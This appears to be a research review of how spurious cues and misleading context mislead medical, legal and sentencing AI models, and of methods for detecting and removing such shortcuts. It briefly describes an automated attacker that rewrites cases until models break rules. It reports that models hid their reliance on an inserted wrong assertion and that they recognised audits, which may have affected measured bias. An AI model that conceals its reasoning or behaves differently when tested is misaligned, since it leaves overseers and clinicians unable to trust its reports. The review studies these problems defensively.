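A medical language model often reads material that somebody else has selected, such as earlier notes or search results. If one doctor records a wrong diagnosis and others copy it into later notes, the mistake can look like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested how easily such material misleads models by adding a single sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other it simply asserted that the wrong option was correct.

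The study covered a small open model (R1-14B), a larger open model (gpt-oss-120b) and GPT-5.4, a commercial model that OpenAI released in March 2026.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answers that did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 87% |

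The last column comes from a subset of 1,153 questions. Most answers in that subset that did not mention the assertion had still adopted it, including 61% of GPT-5.4's. A doctor reading such an answer would see an ordinary medical explanation and no sign of where the conclusion came from.

The larger effect of the bare assertion is surprising because it contains no medical content. The models may treat a stated answer almost as an instruction. An assertion raised the share of GPT-5.4's answers that matched the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, by 53 when it had no particular source and by only 4 when it came from the patient. Discounting the patient may be reasonable on an exam question, but in a hospital the copied misdiagnosis would carry a doctor's authority.

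Open models also show their reasoning trace, the text they write before the answer. The trace mentioned the added sentence far more often than the answer did. To study the exceptions, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B chose the wrong option without mentioning the sentence. They cut each trace at several points, added the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish 30 times. The wrong answer typically became the more likely outcome about a third of the way through the trace when the sentence contained fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The fabricated evidence seems to have influenced the reasoning early, and the assertion only near the end. But models may normally settle on an answer late, and the experiment did not include undisturbed traces for comparison.

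Access to the trace made the errors easier to catch. A second language model that was told what to look for detected 78% of the misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The best detection rate for any model from answers alone was 32%. The researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so these rates are probably optimistic. Companies such as OpenAI withhold the full traces of their commercial models, so a hospital that used GPT-5.4 could check only its answers.

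These were all multiple-choice questions, but similar failures occur in open-ended advice. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites a case with distracting stories or leading suggestions until a model breaks a rule it had followed before. None of the six models tested on 192 open-ended cases was robust. Because the attacker searches for weaknesses, the result shows that failures exist but not how often ordinary patients would trigger them.

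### Newer models

These findings may be partly out of date. None of the studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, and the drug-use and MedPerturb results come from models that are at least two years old. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests, more capable models resisted fabricated evidence better, although GPT-5.4 still accepted a bare assertion about half the time.

A benchmark question that gives away its answer will also do so to a newer model, and a better language model may find more of the clues. Newer models also do not reliably detect that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes described nonexistent images more often than its predecessors.

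Recent exam results are more encouraging. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the Spanish exams that doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists took in January 2026 to enter specialty training. The models came out before the exams took place, so they could not have memorised these papers. The best model answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, and a classifier that used only surface features did no better. The models were not clearly more likely to be right on questions whose answers could be guessed from those features, so that kind of shortcut explains little of their success.

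The models still did worse on questions with images than on other questions. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third as high when they had the image and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld it, so the models did use the images.

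## Misleading cues in legal texts

A model that predicts how a court will rule would help someone decide whether to bring a claim or settle it. That person has a claim form, some evidence, and perhaps the other side's reply. Researchers rarely have any of these. The UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, gives researchers little access to its claim and response forms, so they train models on published judgments instead.

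A judge writes the judgment after deciding the case, and selects and words the facts to support the decision. The text can therefore leak the outcome, either blatantly, as when the judge writes that a claim "succeeds", or subtly, as when the judge leaves out a fact that turned out not to matter. Deleting the final ruling removes only the blatant leaks.

### Giveaway phrases in employment claims

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such giveaways help prediction. They split 13,253 tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims, since one judgment may uphold a holiday pay claim and reject a discrimination claim. DeepSeek, a language model, labelled 32,030 claims as won, lost or other for training, and a human expert labelled the remaining 1,128 for testing.

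The prediction models received a description of the claim, usually a few words long, and a summary of the facts of about 80 words, rather than the judgments themselves. Language models wrote both, and the instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the outcome out. Even so, at least one of two human annotators found that the text revealed the outcome for 289 of the test claims (25.6%). Nearly all the standard classifiers scored higher on those claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that counted single words, probably because "failed" reveals little without the words that identify who failed.

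The main model used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of them that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "respondents failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the model with and without the flagged phrases.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Model with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Full model, with flagged phrases masked at test time | 60.85 |
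| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Human experts with the same summaries | About 51 |

A model given only the flagged phrases outperforms the experts. Masking those phrases lowers the full model's score by 1.4 points, which shows that it relied on them, though not heavily. If these figures were accuracies, the drop would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims. After retraining, the score nearly returns to its original level. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but still find useful signals without them, so judgments remain usable if researchers audit them first.

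This optimistic reading holds only if DeepSeek flagged most of the leakage, and the evidence for that is weak. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked 30 of the phrases. They agreed on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, so a reviewer who called every phrase leakage would have agreed with it as often as the candidate did.

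Mistakes in the flagging could distort the results in either direction. The researchers give "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of leakage, but it sounds like the name of a claim about wages, which a claimant would know before any hearing. If many flagged phrases are like this, the score of 56.07 overstates what leakage can do alone. But if DeepSeek missed many real giveaways, the retrained model could have switched to those, and its score would hardly have changed. Masking phrases also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's choice of which facts to include.

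The retraining result shows that the model does not need those 200 phrases, but the remaining signal may not have existed before the hearing.

The model's lead over the experts does not settle this either. The experts read the same summaries with the same giveaways, so leakage that any reader would notice cannot explain the lead. The model may have picked up cues too subtle for people to notice. It had also learned from 32,030 examples how often each kind of claim succeeds, which is useful and legitimate knowledge.

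### The same cases before and after the ruling

A more direct test uses documents that a court wrote before it ruled. The European Court of Human Rights, which decides complaints against states, sends some applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. It publishes the summary and questions, often years before the judgment.

In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained three kinds of model to predict whether the court would find a violation. Each model learned either from these early documents or from the facts sections of the final judgments, and the cases were the same both times. These are the macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for cases decided in 2019:

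| Model | Early documents | Facts in final judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model using word sequences | 65 | 79 |
| H-BERT, a neural language model | 64 | 92 |
| LEGAL-BERT, pre-trained on legal texts | 60 | 90 |

For test years from 2016 to 2019, scores were 58 to 67 with the early documents and 75 to 92 with the judgments. The two neural models usually beat the linear one by a wide margin on judgments but had no advantage on the early documents. Their advantage apparently came from patterns that appear in the text only once the court has investigated and ruled. The linear model did about as well on judgments trimmed to the length of the early documents as on full ones, so length does not explain the gap between the two document types.

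Leakage does not account for the whole gap. The early documents give only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the government's, and the government's evidence exists before the ruling. The result also did not hold for cases decided in one year, 2020, when scores on judgments fell to between 56 and 62, about the same as on the early documents. Medvedeva and colleagues could not find out why.

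Even allowing for this, a gap of 11 to 30 points in four years out of five is far larger than the point or so that the tribunal model lost when phrases were masked. The courts and inputs differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that hindsight affects much more of a judgment than a list of phrases can capture.

### Removing one cue and finding another

A second study of the European court shows how a model can recover its score without learning any more law. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined a dataset in which about 2,600 of 7,000 training cases were "inadmissible". The court had rejected these applications without examining whether anyone's rights had been violated, often for a formal reason such as a missed deadline, but the dataset labelled them all "no violation".

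The court also lays these cases out differently. Their facts sections open with a stock sentence naming the applicant's representative. Their paragraph numbers are lower because other judgments begin with a separate section on procedure. A model could therefore spot many "no violation" cases from the numbering alone.

The standard model relied on paragraph numbers. Its macro-F1 fell from 81.23 on ordinary test cases to 51.16 when the researchers deleted them. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.67, but much of what it relied on was single words that correlated with the outcome. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into a case where the court had found a violation, the model's prediction flipped. A similar shift to another spurious cue may have happened undetected when Watson and colleagues retrained their model.

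Santosh and colleagues next had a legal expert pick out spurious words from a list of predictive ones. They used adversarial training to discourage the model from encoding those words, the length of the text and the country concerned. The score stayed at 81.53. To see whether the model now used the right evidence, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions with those the expert considered relevant. The overlap was 34%, compared with 30% for the standard model and 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. On three related tasks, the overlap was about 45% for the adversarially trained model and 37% for random choice. The sample was small and methods for measuring a paragraph's influence are imprecise, but the researchers suspect that the model was now relying on spurious cues they had not found.

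The two teams disagree about whether the country is a spurious cue. Santosh and colleagues removed it because a judge's ruling should not depend on which government is accused. Medvedeva and colleagues kept it because some states repeatedly violate particular rights. Each choice suits a different user. An applicant estimating the chance of success should want to know the country's record, but a court that used the same prediction to help decide the case would be judging the state partly on other people's cases.

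Other legal models have relied on even less meaningful cues. In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reversed one of LEGAL-BERT's predictions with a small change of characters that barely affected the meaning. The tokens that most influenced the model's predictions were mostly punctuation marks and function words like "of". Deleting text that did not state who did what improved results on three legal datasets, as did steering the model's attention away from such text. Neither method is likely to help much with hindsight, though, because "the claimant failed to prove the dismissal" also states who did what.

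Newer language models can write out a legal argument before they give a verdict, but they may cite a law without applying it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a way to check this by keeping the facts fixed, replacing the relevant legal provision with another, and asking the model again. If the two provisions require different verdicts but the model gives the same one, it did not rely on the law it cited.

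### Dialect as evidence of guilt

When someone asks a language model to judge or sentence a defendant, irrelevant facts about the person can act as spurious cues. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English or Standardized American English. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as a tweet and its translation into the other dialect. The prompts never mentioned race.

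In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime, with a text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. In another test, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standardized American English.

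The tweets contained no evidence of guilt, so the models had little besides the language to go on, and a real case file might have outweighed the effect. The experiment is still good evidence that the association existed. It also showed a limit of safety training at the time. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor did when asked directly, but its associations with the dialect were no more favourable.

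### Changing one detail in a real case

More recent experiments use fuller cases. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, to produce 177,100 versions. They then asked 16 models for a sentence and estimated the effect of each detail with a regression:

ln(months in prison + 1) = case effect + α × changed detail

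The case effect accounts for everything the versions of a case share, so α measures only the effect of the altered detail. An α of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

With randomness set to its minimum, changing one detail altered the output in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes are noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. But noise has no consistent direction, and 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting showed more statistically significant effects than chance would produce. The models affected by sex generally gave women shorter sentences, and those affected by household registration tended to give longer sentences to defendants registered in rural areas. Studies of human courts have found both patterns. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models.

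The level of the court had one of the strongest effects. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the court's level predicts a long sentence without being a reason for one, much as the use of a portable scanner predicts that a patient is sicker.

Models that gave prison sentences closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, possibly because they had learned from the courts' own records. But none was accurate enough to be useful, with an average error of about 65 months. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

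### Why swapping names finds so little

Newer models tend to show small effects in tests that change only a name. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, pairs of short cases. In one pair, a first-time offender caught with two grams of marijuana was called either James Smith or Jamal Washington, and the model recommended a diversion programme, probation or prison. Changing the name or race changed 3.7% of decisions in criminal cases and 0.9% in assessments of legal claims. Trivial edits, such as a synonym or a comma, changed about 5%.

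Each of those figures comes from only about 110 comparisons, so the true rate for criminal cases could plausibly be as high as 9%. The researchers also wrote cases from the records of real defendants scored by COMPAS, a court risk score covered in a later section. GPT-5.2 changed 7.5% of its decisions on these cases when the name or race changed, which is still within the range of noise. It changed 14% when the risk assessment came from a different source and 16% when the wording emphasised rehabilitation instead of reoffending. A flip rate does not measure the direction of the changes, so even a high one would not show which defendants the model treated worse.

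Names may be a weak cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race in four ways: by name, by dialect, by earlier conversations and by stating it outright. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. Some were requests for legal advice, such as whether an employer who did not pay overtime was breaking the law.

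The answers to Black and White users were nearly the same on average when names signaled race, but they often differed when the cue was dialect or an explicit label. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. The researchers also measured how each cue shifted the answers across all the prompts. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 within the same type of cue, while shifts for the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different types. The models were apparently responding more to the particular words than to race as a category. A developer who tested only names could therefore declare a model fair when it still treated people differently by dialect.

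Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that models judged speakers of African American English more negatively when a matching text in standard English appeared next to theirs. Further training reduced some of the bias when the models were given one text at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to pairs. The models were judging character from tweets, but a prompt containing statements from two co-defendants would create a similar comparison.

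Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models role-play jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented US criminal cases. The jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own. Emotional statements by the defendant often backfired, making the average verdict more severe in 15 of the 20 models. Since the prompts told the models to be people with strong leanings, these results may reflect accurate acting rather than the models' own bias. The findings matter more to lawyers who rehearse trials with simulated juries than to anyone who wants a model to act as a judge.

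Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons, although the method did detect disparities they had planted. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. To check a model before using it, a court would have to vary dialect and the order of the material as well as names, in case files that the model could not distinguish from real ones.

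## How shortcuts are detected

Changing a name or dialect in a case file tests whether a trained model relies on that one suspected cue. Developers can also look for shortcuts before training, using only the dataset. Other checks require a trained model, and some also require either access to its internal features or software that can edit its inputs realistically.

### Screening the data

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can read it from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a procedure that measures both properties for each attribute recorded with the data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model trained on images from a cancer clinic, where doctors often put a ruler beside the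 lesion, and from a general skin clinic with different cameras. The model may learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, but those associations would not help it assess a smartphone photograph.

The first measure, utility, is the information that an attribute A carries about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the worked example of 1,000 patients, half are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether an image has the marker reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the marker's utility is 0.53. The genuine sign's utility is 0.28. (Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the measure and correct it for chance.)

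The second measure, detectability, is how well a model can read the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict A, collect its predictions Â on data held out from training, and calculate

detectability = H(A) − H(A | Â)

Testing whether a network can predict an attribute from images can mislead if the attribute is correlated with the label. In *Data AUDIT*, a forerunner of G-AUDIT, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) invented an artefact and recorded it more often for malignant skin lesions than for benign ones, without changing the images. Networks still predicted the artefact well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions. The artefact no longer seemed detectable when the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

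G-AUDIT trains a separate attribute predictor for each label when the disease affects the input. It does not do this when the input affects the outcome, as a patient's condition affects whether they die. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so controlling for death would create a link between wounds and disease that does not exist among patients in general.

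Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

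The researchers had resized every image to the same size, so the network must have derived the original height and width from other traces. The original dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic.

A marker that appeared on 63% of ill patients' images and 37% of well patients' images would have a utility of about 0.05. To estimate how much such a cue could harm performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the images and varied its utility. They trained a model at each level and tested it on images where the correlation held and on images where it was completely reversed. At the utilities measured for the real attributes, reversing the correlation lowered AUC by about 0.2. This is a worst case for a single cue, since real cues are harder to detect and their correlations rarely reverse completely, but a real dataset may contain several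 spurious cues that change together.

In clinical notes, the highest-risk attribute was medical specialty, which a conventional fairness check might again overlook. In 5,201 excerpts labelled for whether doctors' wording stigmatised patients, specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three labelling tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women.

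The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable, as expected when the treatments are columns in the input. The estimated worst-case loss for some attributes again reached 0.2.

An attribute with high utility and high detectability can be a genuine sign rather than a shortcut, and the audit alone cannot show which it is. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to domain experts to judge which attributes a model may legitimately use. Ventilator use, for example, reflects how ill a patient is, but also a doctor's judgement and a hospital's habits.

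The audit also cannot prove that a model relies on a cue, because no model exists yet, but it seems to predict reliance fairly well. When Pavlak and colleagues planted artefacts of equal utility in skin images, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses in AUC, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The procedure identified the artefact as visible in 32 of 36 tests. The four it missed involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on the models.

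Low utility does not guarantee that a model will be fair. Skin colour scored zero because it did not predict malignancy in this collection, but a model may still do badly on dark skin if few of its training images show it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Daneshjou and colleagues that found this problem in leading skin models.

G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have automatically found cues such as chest drains, which other researchers found by inspecting images. That seems too optimistic, because someone would first have to record which images contain a drain.

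Detector models avoid this problem for cues that developers can create artificially. Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 chest X-rays with no disease, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. They then tested each detector on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health. A detector should not separate patients with the disease from those without it on the original images, which all came from the same hospitals, but it should separate them perfectly after the researchers altered one group's images. The contrast detectors scored AUCs of 0.47 to 0.49 on the original images, and all the detectors separated the two groups perfectly after the alteration.

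The first test is needed because fluid in the lungs also changes how bright an X-ray looks, and a detector that responded to the disease would be useless. Certified detectors can screen any similar dataset, even one without recorded attributes, and they found the contrast and sharpness cues in COVIDx this way. But each detector finds only the cue its developers chose.

### Testing a trained model

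The simplest check on a trained model is to compare its accuracy across groups. A large difference is a good reason to suspect a shortcut but weak proof of one, because the groups may differ in other ways, as when patients with chest drains also have larger lung collapses. The groups that matter most also tend to be small. If a group has 50 patients and the model is right for 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way.

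A cue-only test trains a second model on only the suspected cue. If this model scores nearly as well as the full one, the cue is enough to explain the full model's score. Zech and colleagues' rule that ranked patients only by hospital was a test of this kind, as was the tribunal model trained on 200 giveaway phrases. The test does not prove that the full model uses the cue, because the full model could have reached the same score in another way. It also assumes that the second model receives no genuine signs, but a crop of an X-ray's corner meant to contain only the marker might include part of the patient's shoulder.

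Masking the cue at test time gives direct evidence of reliance, but the drop in accuracy can greatly understate it. The best predictor in the worked example follows the marker for all 1,000 patients. If someone masks the marker, the predictor uses the sign instead:

| Change to the marker | Accuracy | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – |
| Masked | 80% | 26% |
| Reversed | 10% | 100% |

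Masking changes 260 predictions but lowers accuracy by only 10 points, because 180 correct predictions become wrong and 80 wrong ones become correct. The tribunal model's macro-F1 also falls only slightly after masking, but more of its predictions may have changed than that fall suggests. Auditors should therefore count the changed predictions and, where possible, test the model with the cue reversed as well as removed.

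Masking can also miss a cue that appears in several places, like the signs of the source hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. Conversely, the mask itself can change the model's output and falsely suggest a cue, since the training images may not have included black rectangles. Masking random areas of the same size gives a useful comparison.

Researchers can test a model on data from another hospital without first suspecting a particular cue, which makes external testing the best general check of a trained model. But a drop in the score doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut, since the new hospital may have different patients or label diseases differently. A good score can also be misleading if the same shortcut works on the external data.

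### Editing the input

Some cues cannot be covered. To find out whether a model uses one disease as a cue for another, a researcher would need two X-rays of the same person that differ only in the first disease. Image generators can approximate such a pair. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with a model that modifies existing images. Given a real X-ray and a short description of a finding, the combined tool adds the finding to the image.

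Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings tested were present in 89% to 99% of the cases where they were requested. Emphysema and lung nodules were present in only 76% and 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no recorded findings, used a tool to add one finding to each, and measured how the predictions of four existing models changed. If a model judged each disease on its own evidence, adding fluid around the lungs should not raise its prediction of a hernia. All four models changed their predictions for diseases that the researchers had not asked the tool to add. The effect was especially strong in ElixrB, whose predictions of pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised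 its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The researchers concluded that the models use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for predicting others.

The percentiles may make the effect look larger than it is because they measure a prediction's rank. If a model gives most healthy patients nearly the same low probability, a tiny increase can move one patient's prediction far up the ranking.

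A more serious problem is that the edits added findings nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show most other findings, and in 92% of those edited to show oedema. A model that raised its prediction of an enlarged heart was therefore often right. Oedema also appeared in 46% of the images edited to show an enlarged heart. These side effects are less likely to explain the changes in the hernia predictions, because most edited images contained no medically unrelated findings. Limiting the analysis to images in which radiologists saw only the requested change would give a cleaner test.

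Edits can also leave traces that radiologists cannot see. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector separated RoentGen's synthetic X-rays from real ones with an AUC of 0.05, which is nearly perfect separation with the scores reversed. RoentMod uses parts of the same generator, so a diagnostic model might react to a change in contrast rather than to the added disease. Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of pixel brightness, but they acknowledge that invisible changes could affect the test. One safeguard would be to run images through the editor without requesting a new finding, then subtract any resulting change in predictions from the change measured when a disease is added.

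RadEdit, another image editor, reduces side effects by confining its changes to one area, but a person has to outline that area on every image. An older family of methods looks for the smallest change to an image that would alter the model's prediction. A researcher using these methods does not have to name a cue first, but someone still has to interpret the change, and many of the methods produce low-resolution images.

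### Looking inside the model

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. In the simplest version, each pixel's value is the gradient of the prediction, meaning how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Heat maps have exposed obvious cues such as X-ray markers, but experts must look through many maps. Cooke and colleagues describe studies in which the maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. Such a map may show little more than the edges in the image.

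Even an accurate heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the model's output, not which feature in that area mattered. A bright patch over the lower chest could reflect fluid around the lungs or breast tissue that indicates the patient's sex. Cues such as contrast are spread over the whole image and may not produce a distinct patch.

OSCAR is a method that compares heat maps statistically instead of relying on someone to inspect them. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed it to test whether a model looks in the same places as a network that predicts a suspected attribute, such as sex:

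1. Take the model under test (T), train a network to predict the attribute (S), and train a baseline diagnostic model on data in which the attribute does not predict the label (B).
2. Make a heat map from each model for every test image, and divide the maps into the same regions.
3. Rank the regions of each map by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Calculate the correlation between the rankings for T and S that remains after accounting for B.

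The last step uses a partial correlation, where r_TS is the ordinary correlation between T and S:

partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose T and S each have a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, the baseline accounts for all of it, and the partial correlation is zero. If their correlation is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.73.

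Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models trained to detect pleural effusion in 10,000 CheXpert X-rays. All but 50 of the images showed either women with effusion or men without it. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 and fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the training data, so the method responded to a shortcut they had deliberately created.

How strongly the models encoded sex was a much poorer guide, as Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing had found for age. With one type of network, a simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features with an AUC of 0.924 after the most skewed training and 0.909 after balanced training, yet the balanced model had much better worst-group accuracy. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) also treats encoding as necessary for a shortcut but not proof of one.

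OSCAR's evidence is correlational, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues also tried suppressing the regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute. For a network that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. It changed little for the X-ray networks, rising from 26% to 30% in one and falling from 35% to 33% in the other. The researchers suggest that a fixed map cannot target the shortcut well because effusion appears in different places in different patients.

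The method also needs reliable heat maps and images that line up with one another. A hospital that has bought a finished model could in principle use the method, but it would need enough suitable data to train the other two networks.

Many other detectors work on a model's internal features, and some are unreliable. *SHORTKIT-ML* tested 12 on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Another four never reported one, because the artificial data lacked the training or prediction information they needed. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed the weakest shortcuts, which only five detectors flagged. On CheXpert, between six and eight of 13 detectors flagged sex as a shortcut. Without the three that always report one, the count was three to five out of ten. Most of these detectors measure whether a model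 encodes an attribute, so even full agreement among them would not show that the model relies on it.

### Cues that nobody has named

Most of these methods test for a cue that someone already suspects. A hospital can check whether a model relies on markers, scanners or patients' ages and still miss any cue it did not think to record.

Slice discovery methods try to find spurious cues by searching for sets of similar cases in which a model makes unusually many errors. They differ mainly in how they define similarity. Konforti and colleagues describe several of these methods. GEORGE clusters a model's internal features separately for each label, while Spotlight looks for dense regions where the model's loss is high. Domino uses a separate model that represents images and text together, so it can also suggest a description of each set.

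In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested a version of Domino on chest X-rays with problems they had planted. In the first case, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data where medical devices mostly appeared in patients without a collapse. In the second, X-rays taken from the side were very rare among patients with enlarged hearts. In the third, they gave 30% of the abnormal front-view images the wrong label. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 300 test images each time.

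The measure was the share of the top ten images in a discovered set that belonged to the affected group. The baseline, which involved no search, was that group's share of all misclassified images.

| Planted problem | Baseline | Search using images only | Best result using other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices as a shortcut | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rare side views | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

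For the shortcut, the search was only modestly better than looking through the model's mistakes. The 0.91 result came from scan records that already listed the relevant attribute, the view each image shows. With wrong labels, only three of the seven kinds of input did better than the baseline, and searches that used the scan records alone often found no usable set.

Even these figures overstate how well the method would work in a hospital. The method could return up to five sets, and Liu and colleagues reported the one that best matched the planted group. A hospital would not know which set that was. The words associated with the errors may be more useful. For the device shortcut, terms such as "tube" and "line" consistently stood out in the text, which would give a radiologist a good idea of what to test next.

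Real datasets are likely to be harder. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for slice discovery mainly use simplified spurious correlations, such as birds and their backgrounds. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the discovered groups may make little sense to a clinician. Descriptions from a separate language model can help, but Konforti and colleagues caution that these descriptions may be wrong about why the tested model failed.

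CB-SLICE uses models that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most affect the model's mistaken diagnoses, groups the mistakes by them, and names the concepts that define each group. Konforti and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. Its explanations follow the model's actual calculation more closely, but it works only for models built in this way and requires a list of concepts. A cue missing from that list may stay unnamed.

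Clustering heat maps can also reveal shortcuts, and it does not depend on the model making mistakes. A search for errors, by contrast, can find a shortcut only if the available data include cases where the shortcut fails. For example, the networks that recognised the source of early COVID-19 images made almost no errors on new images from the same collections, so there was no group of failures to find until someone tested them on images from elsewhere.

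## How cues are balanced or removed

In the example of 1,000 patients, the marker is useful to a model only because it is much more common among the ill. A developer can break that link without collecting new images by giving each patient a weight in training:

weight = P(label) × P(cue) / P(label, cue)

The numerator is the share of patients who would have the patient's combination of label and cue if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Half of the patients are ill and half of the images have the marker, so the numerator is always 0.25.

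| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, marker | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.556 | 250 |
| Ill, no marker | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Well, marker | 50 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Well, no marker | 450 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.556 | 250 |

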